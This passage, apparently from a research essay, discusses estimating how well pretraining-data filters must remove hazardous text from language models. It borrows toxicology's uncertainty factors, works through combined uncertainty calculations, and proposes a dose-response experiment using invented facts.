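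Recall also depends on who decides what counts as hazardous. Friedrich and colleagues removed 96,000 unsafe images with one classifier, then ran three others on the 7.85 million images it had passed. At least one of the three flagged 14.7% of those images, a majority flagged 1.0%, and all three flagged 0.1%. If all 96,000 removals were correct, the first classifier's recall was about 8%, 55% or 92%, depending on which standard defines an unsafe image. Experts might agree more closely about weapons text than these classifiers did about images, but a claim of 99.9% recall means little without a precise definition of what the filter should catch.

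Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) note in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* that the size of training datasets makes it hard to be sure that all harmful material has been removed. Casper and colleagues warn that a filtering failure may become apparent only at the end of a long training run, when fixing it may require training the model again.

### From an experiment to a real model

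Even with a perfect measurement of recall, the estimate of the tolerable dose *D* could still be wrong. Any experiment that a developer can safely run differs from the real case in several ways, each of which could change it.

| Extrapolation | Reason the dose may change | Likely effect on *D* |
|---|---|---|
| Small model to large model | Larger models learn from fewer exposures | Lower |
| Harmless subject to weapons text | Ordinary science may reveal more or less of the subject | Unknown |
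| Test score to practical help | A real task needs many facts and skills at once | Higher |
| Small corpus to large corpus | The share may matter as well as the count | Same or higher |
| Pretrained model to finished product | Further training and search tools can add ability | Lower |

The last row has had less attention than the others. Friedrich and colleagues fine-tuned their image models on a small set of attractive pictures that four classifiers rated safe. The share of unsafe outputs rose in every model. Among models trained on the full-size corpora, it rose most in the one pretrained without unsafe images, from 16.6% to 25.3%. The researchers suspect that the models simply became better at drawing. The gap between that model and the one with 9.6% unsafe pretraining images shrank from 9.8 percentage points to 6.9. The filter still helped, but a benchmark dose estimated from the pretrained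 models would not apply to the fine-tuned ones.

Further training doesn't always change the comparison this much. When O'Brien and colleagues trained their unfiltered model and a filtered one on almost 99,000 multiple-choice exercises, each gained only about two points on the stricter version of WMDP-Bio that shows the options.

Casper and colleagues suggest that, even with a search tool, a filtered model might be at a disadvantage to an unfiltered one, because human experts are better than novices at finding answers in their field. They knew of no study that had tested this directly in large models.

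### Toxicology's tenfold factors

Toxicologists have to extrapolate from a few hundred laboratory animals to the whole human population. In the 1950s, Lehman and Fitzhugh of the US Food and Drug Administration proposed dividing the highest dose with no observed effect in animals by 100. Regulators now explain the 100 as a factor of ten for differences between species and another ten for differences between people. They sometimes apply more factors, for example when a study was too short.

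Martin, Scholze and Kortenkamp (2013), in *Dispelling urban myths about default uncertainty factors in chemical risk assessment*, argue that the factor of 100 has less support than many regulators assume. An expert committee of the United Nations' food and health agencies endorsed it in 1957 while calling it arbitrary. It was originally meant to cover interactions between chemicals too, but by the early 1980s experts had divided all of it between the two tens. In 1993 the toxicologist Renwick split the tens into smaller factors. His data would have supported higher values for some of them, but he chose values that still multiplied to 100, which he said "would not require a cataclysmic re-evaluation of all possible toxicants!" Martin and colleagues conclude that the factor was meant to be adequate for typical chemicals, not to cover the worst case, and that nobody can say how much protection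 it provides.

Other critics think the factor is too strict, because it multiplies one pessimistic assumption by another. *Application of probabilistic methods to address variability and uncertainty in estimating risks* describes a proposal to replace each fixed factor of ten with a probability distribution that has a median of about 3 and a 5% chance of exceeding 10. The product of two such factors has a 5% chance of exceeding 51, so dividing by 100 would be more cautious than necessary. Martin and colleagues reply that the answer depends on which distributions the analyst chooses. Those distributions are uncertain too, and *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis* explains that allowing for this uncertainty requires a larger factor.

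The dispute is still open. In October 2026 the European Food Safety Authority kept the default factor of 100, because changing a number that regulators use worldwide would need international agreement. *Guidance on default values and uncertainty factors* (Bennekou, Allende and colleagues, 2026) recommends that an international group of experts re-examine the factor's basis and that the authority look into probabilistic methods.

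Developers could copy toxicology's tenfold safety factors, but they would have even less justification for them than toxicologists do. Toxicologists can check a factor against substances with data from both animals and people, whereas nobody has measured a tolerable dose of hazardous text in even one model, let alone compared doses across many subjects and model sizes.

### Combining the uncertainties

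A developer could instead give each extrapolation a range and combine the ranges, much as *A Unified Probabilistic Framework for Dose–Response Assessment of Human Health Effects* (Chiu and Slob, 2015) proposes for chemicals. Suppose that three extrapolations matter, and that each estimate has a 95% chance of being within a factor of ten of the true value. The tenfold range is a guess for illustration.

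The three corrections multiply, so their logarithms add. On a base-10 scale, each has a 95% range of plus or minus 1. If the errors are independent and roughly normal on that scale, their variances add, and the combined range is

$$\pm\sqrt{1^2 + 1^2 + 1^2} = \pm 1.73, \qquad 10^{1.73} \approx 54$$

The tolerable dose is therefore uncertain by a factor of about 54 in either direction. Multiplying the three factors of ten would give 1,000, which overstates the uncertainty because independent errors are rarely all extreme in the same direction.

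If the best estimate of *D* is 100, the range is about 1.9 to 5,400. The next table shows how this range affects the filter requirement.

| Times the item occurs | *D* = 5,400 | *D* = 100 | *D* = 1.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | None | 90% | 99.8% |
| 10,000 | 46% | 99% | 99.98% |
| 100,000 | 94.6% | 99.9% | 99.998% |

Proving that a filter meets the strictest figure would take a perfect score on about 160,000 labelled documents. A developer might settle for 95% confidence that the true dose is no lower than the limit, and ignore the chance that it is higher. The developer would then divide the best estimate by 28, which gives a *D* of 3.5.

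Independence is a strong assumption, and analysts of chemical risk make it too. Crump, Chiu and Subramaniam (2009), in *Issues in Using Human Variability Distributions to Estimate Low-Dose Risk*, describe a method that combines differences in people's sensitivity by assuming that they act independently and multiply. If each pair of errors has a correlation of *ρ*, the combined range for three tenfold factors becomes

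$$\pm\sqrt{3 + 6\rho}$$

With a correlation of 0.5, the uncertainty grows from 54-fold to about 280-fold, and with perfect correlation it reaches 1,000-fold. A negative correlation of −0.25 shrinks it to about 17-fold. Positive correlation seems more likely. For example, if large models learn from rare text better than expected, they may also be better than expected at turning what they learn into practical help.

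The calculation also assumes that each estimate is as likely to be too high as too low. A developer who knows that larger models need fewer exposures should correct *D* for that before adding a range, because even a wide range may not include the true value if its centre is wrong.

### Whether such a loose estimate is useful

A critic could reasonably say that this estimate is too uncertain to set a limit. For an item that occurs 10,000 times, the required filter could be anything from a poor one to one better than anyone has shown to be possible. A company could pick whatever figure suited the filter it already had, and publishing a number such as 99% might lead people to trust it more than the evidence justifies. Toxicologists kept their factor of 100 for decades partly because changing it would have been inconvenient.

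The opposing view is that many decisions don't need a precise *D*. If one filter leaves 500 exposures to an item and another leaves 50, the second is better whatever the tolerable dose is, provided more exposure never reduces the capability. Similarly, Friedrich and colleagues estimated that a model trained on no unsafe images produced between 9.2% and 19.3% unsafe outputs, depending on which of four classifiers they used. With every classifier, that model ranked safest and the rate rose at unsafe-image shares of 1.2% and 5%.

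Some filters also pass or fail at every tolerable dose in the range. A filter with 90% recall fails for an item that occurs a million times, because it leaves 100,000 exposures, far above 5,400. A filter with 99% recall passes for an item that occurs 100 times, because it leaves one exposure on average, which is below 1.9. The result depends on the uncertain part of the estimate only when the number of remaining exposures is between 1.9 and 5,400.

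Researchers should start by testing whichever extrapolation they understand least, since that would narrow the estimate most. With three tenfold uncertainties, reducing one to twofold would cut the total from 54-fold to 28-fold. If one of the three were actually hundredfold, the total would be about 280-fold. Reducing that one to tenfold would bring the total down to 54-fold, while reducing one of the tenfold uncertainties to twofold would leave it at about 180-fold.

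The critic is right that, at least for now, the calculation is too rough to justify releasing a model as safe because its filter reached a particular recall. It is good enough for choosing between filters and planning research.

### A better experiment

The most useful next experiment would measure the tolerable dose of harmless technical knowledge at several model sizes, with most of the doses near the expected benchmark dose. Researchers could invent several thousand facts about an imaginary technical field and write many different documents stating each one. In every training run, they would randomly assign 1,000 facts to each dose, including zero, and reshuffle the assignments between runs. One run would produce a whole dose-response curve, and repeating it with new seeds would show how much the curve varies.

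A reasonable set of models would have 0.1, 0.4, 1.6 and 6.4 billion parameters. The largest has 64 times the parameters of the smallest, so by existing estimates its benchmark dose could be 12 to 200 times lower. If the benchmark dose is about 100 exposures for the smallest model, it would be between 0.5 and 8 for the largest. The smallest model might therefore get doses of 10, 30, 100, 300 and 1,000 exposures, and the largest 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100. With 1,000 four-option questions at each dose, the standard error of the rise in accuracy over zero dose would be about 1.9 points before allowing for differences between runs, which is small enough to detect an extra risk of 10%, a rise of about 7.5 points.

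To test whether the number of exposures or their share of the training text matters, researchers would also train the 1.6-billion-parameter model on half and on twice the usual amount of ordinary text, keeping the number of exposures the same. The three curves would coincide when plotted against exposures if the number matters, or against exposures per token if the share matters.

This would take an estimated 14,000 GPU-hours, slightly less than the roughly 15,600 that O'Brien and colleagues used for one of their runs. The estimate uses the formula they applied to their own training and assumes that small models use the hardware as efficiently as large ones. It also assumes that each model trains on 20 tokens per parameter, with five seeds for the three smaller sizes and for the two extra corpora, and three seeds for the largest model.

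The same models could help with the other extrapolations without more pretraining. If some of the planted facts were steps in invented ten-step procedures, researchers could compare test scores with success at a whole task. They could also fine-tune the models as assistants, give them a search tool and repeat the tests. To test a filter, they could train it on English papers about the imaginary field and run it on the same facts in other languages, in forum posts and in stray paragraphs. They could count every miss because they would know where each fact was planted.

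The serious drawback of invented facts is that a model can't infer them from ordinary science, as it might infer some hazardous facts. A parallel set of runs should therefore use a small real subject, such as cheese-making. Researchers would remove as much text about it as they could find, then put known amounts back. The zero-dose models in those runs would show how much of a real subject a model can work out from related subjects, although their results would also reflect any cheese-making text the researchers missed.
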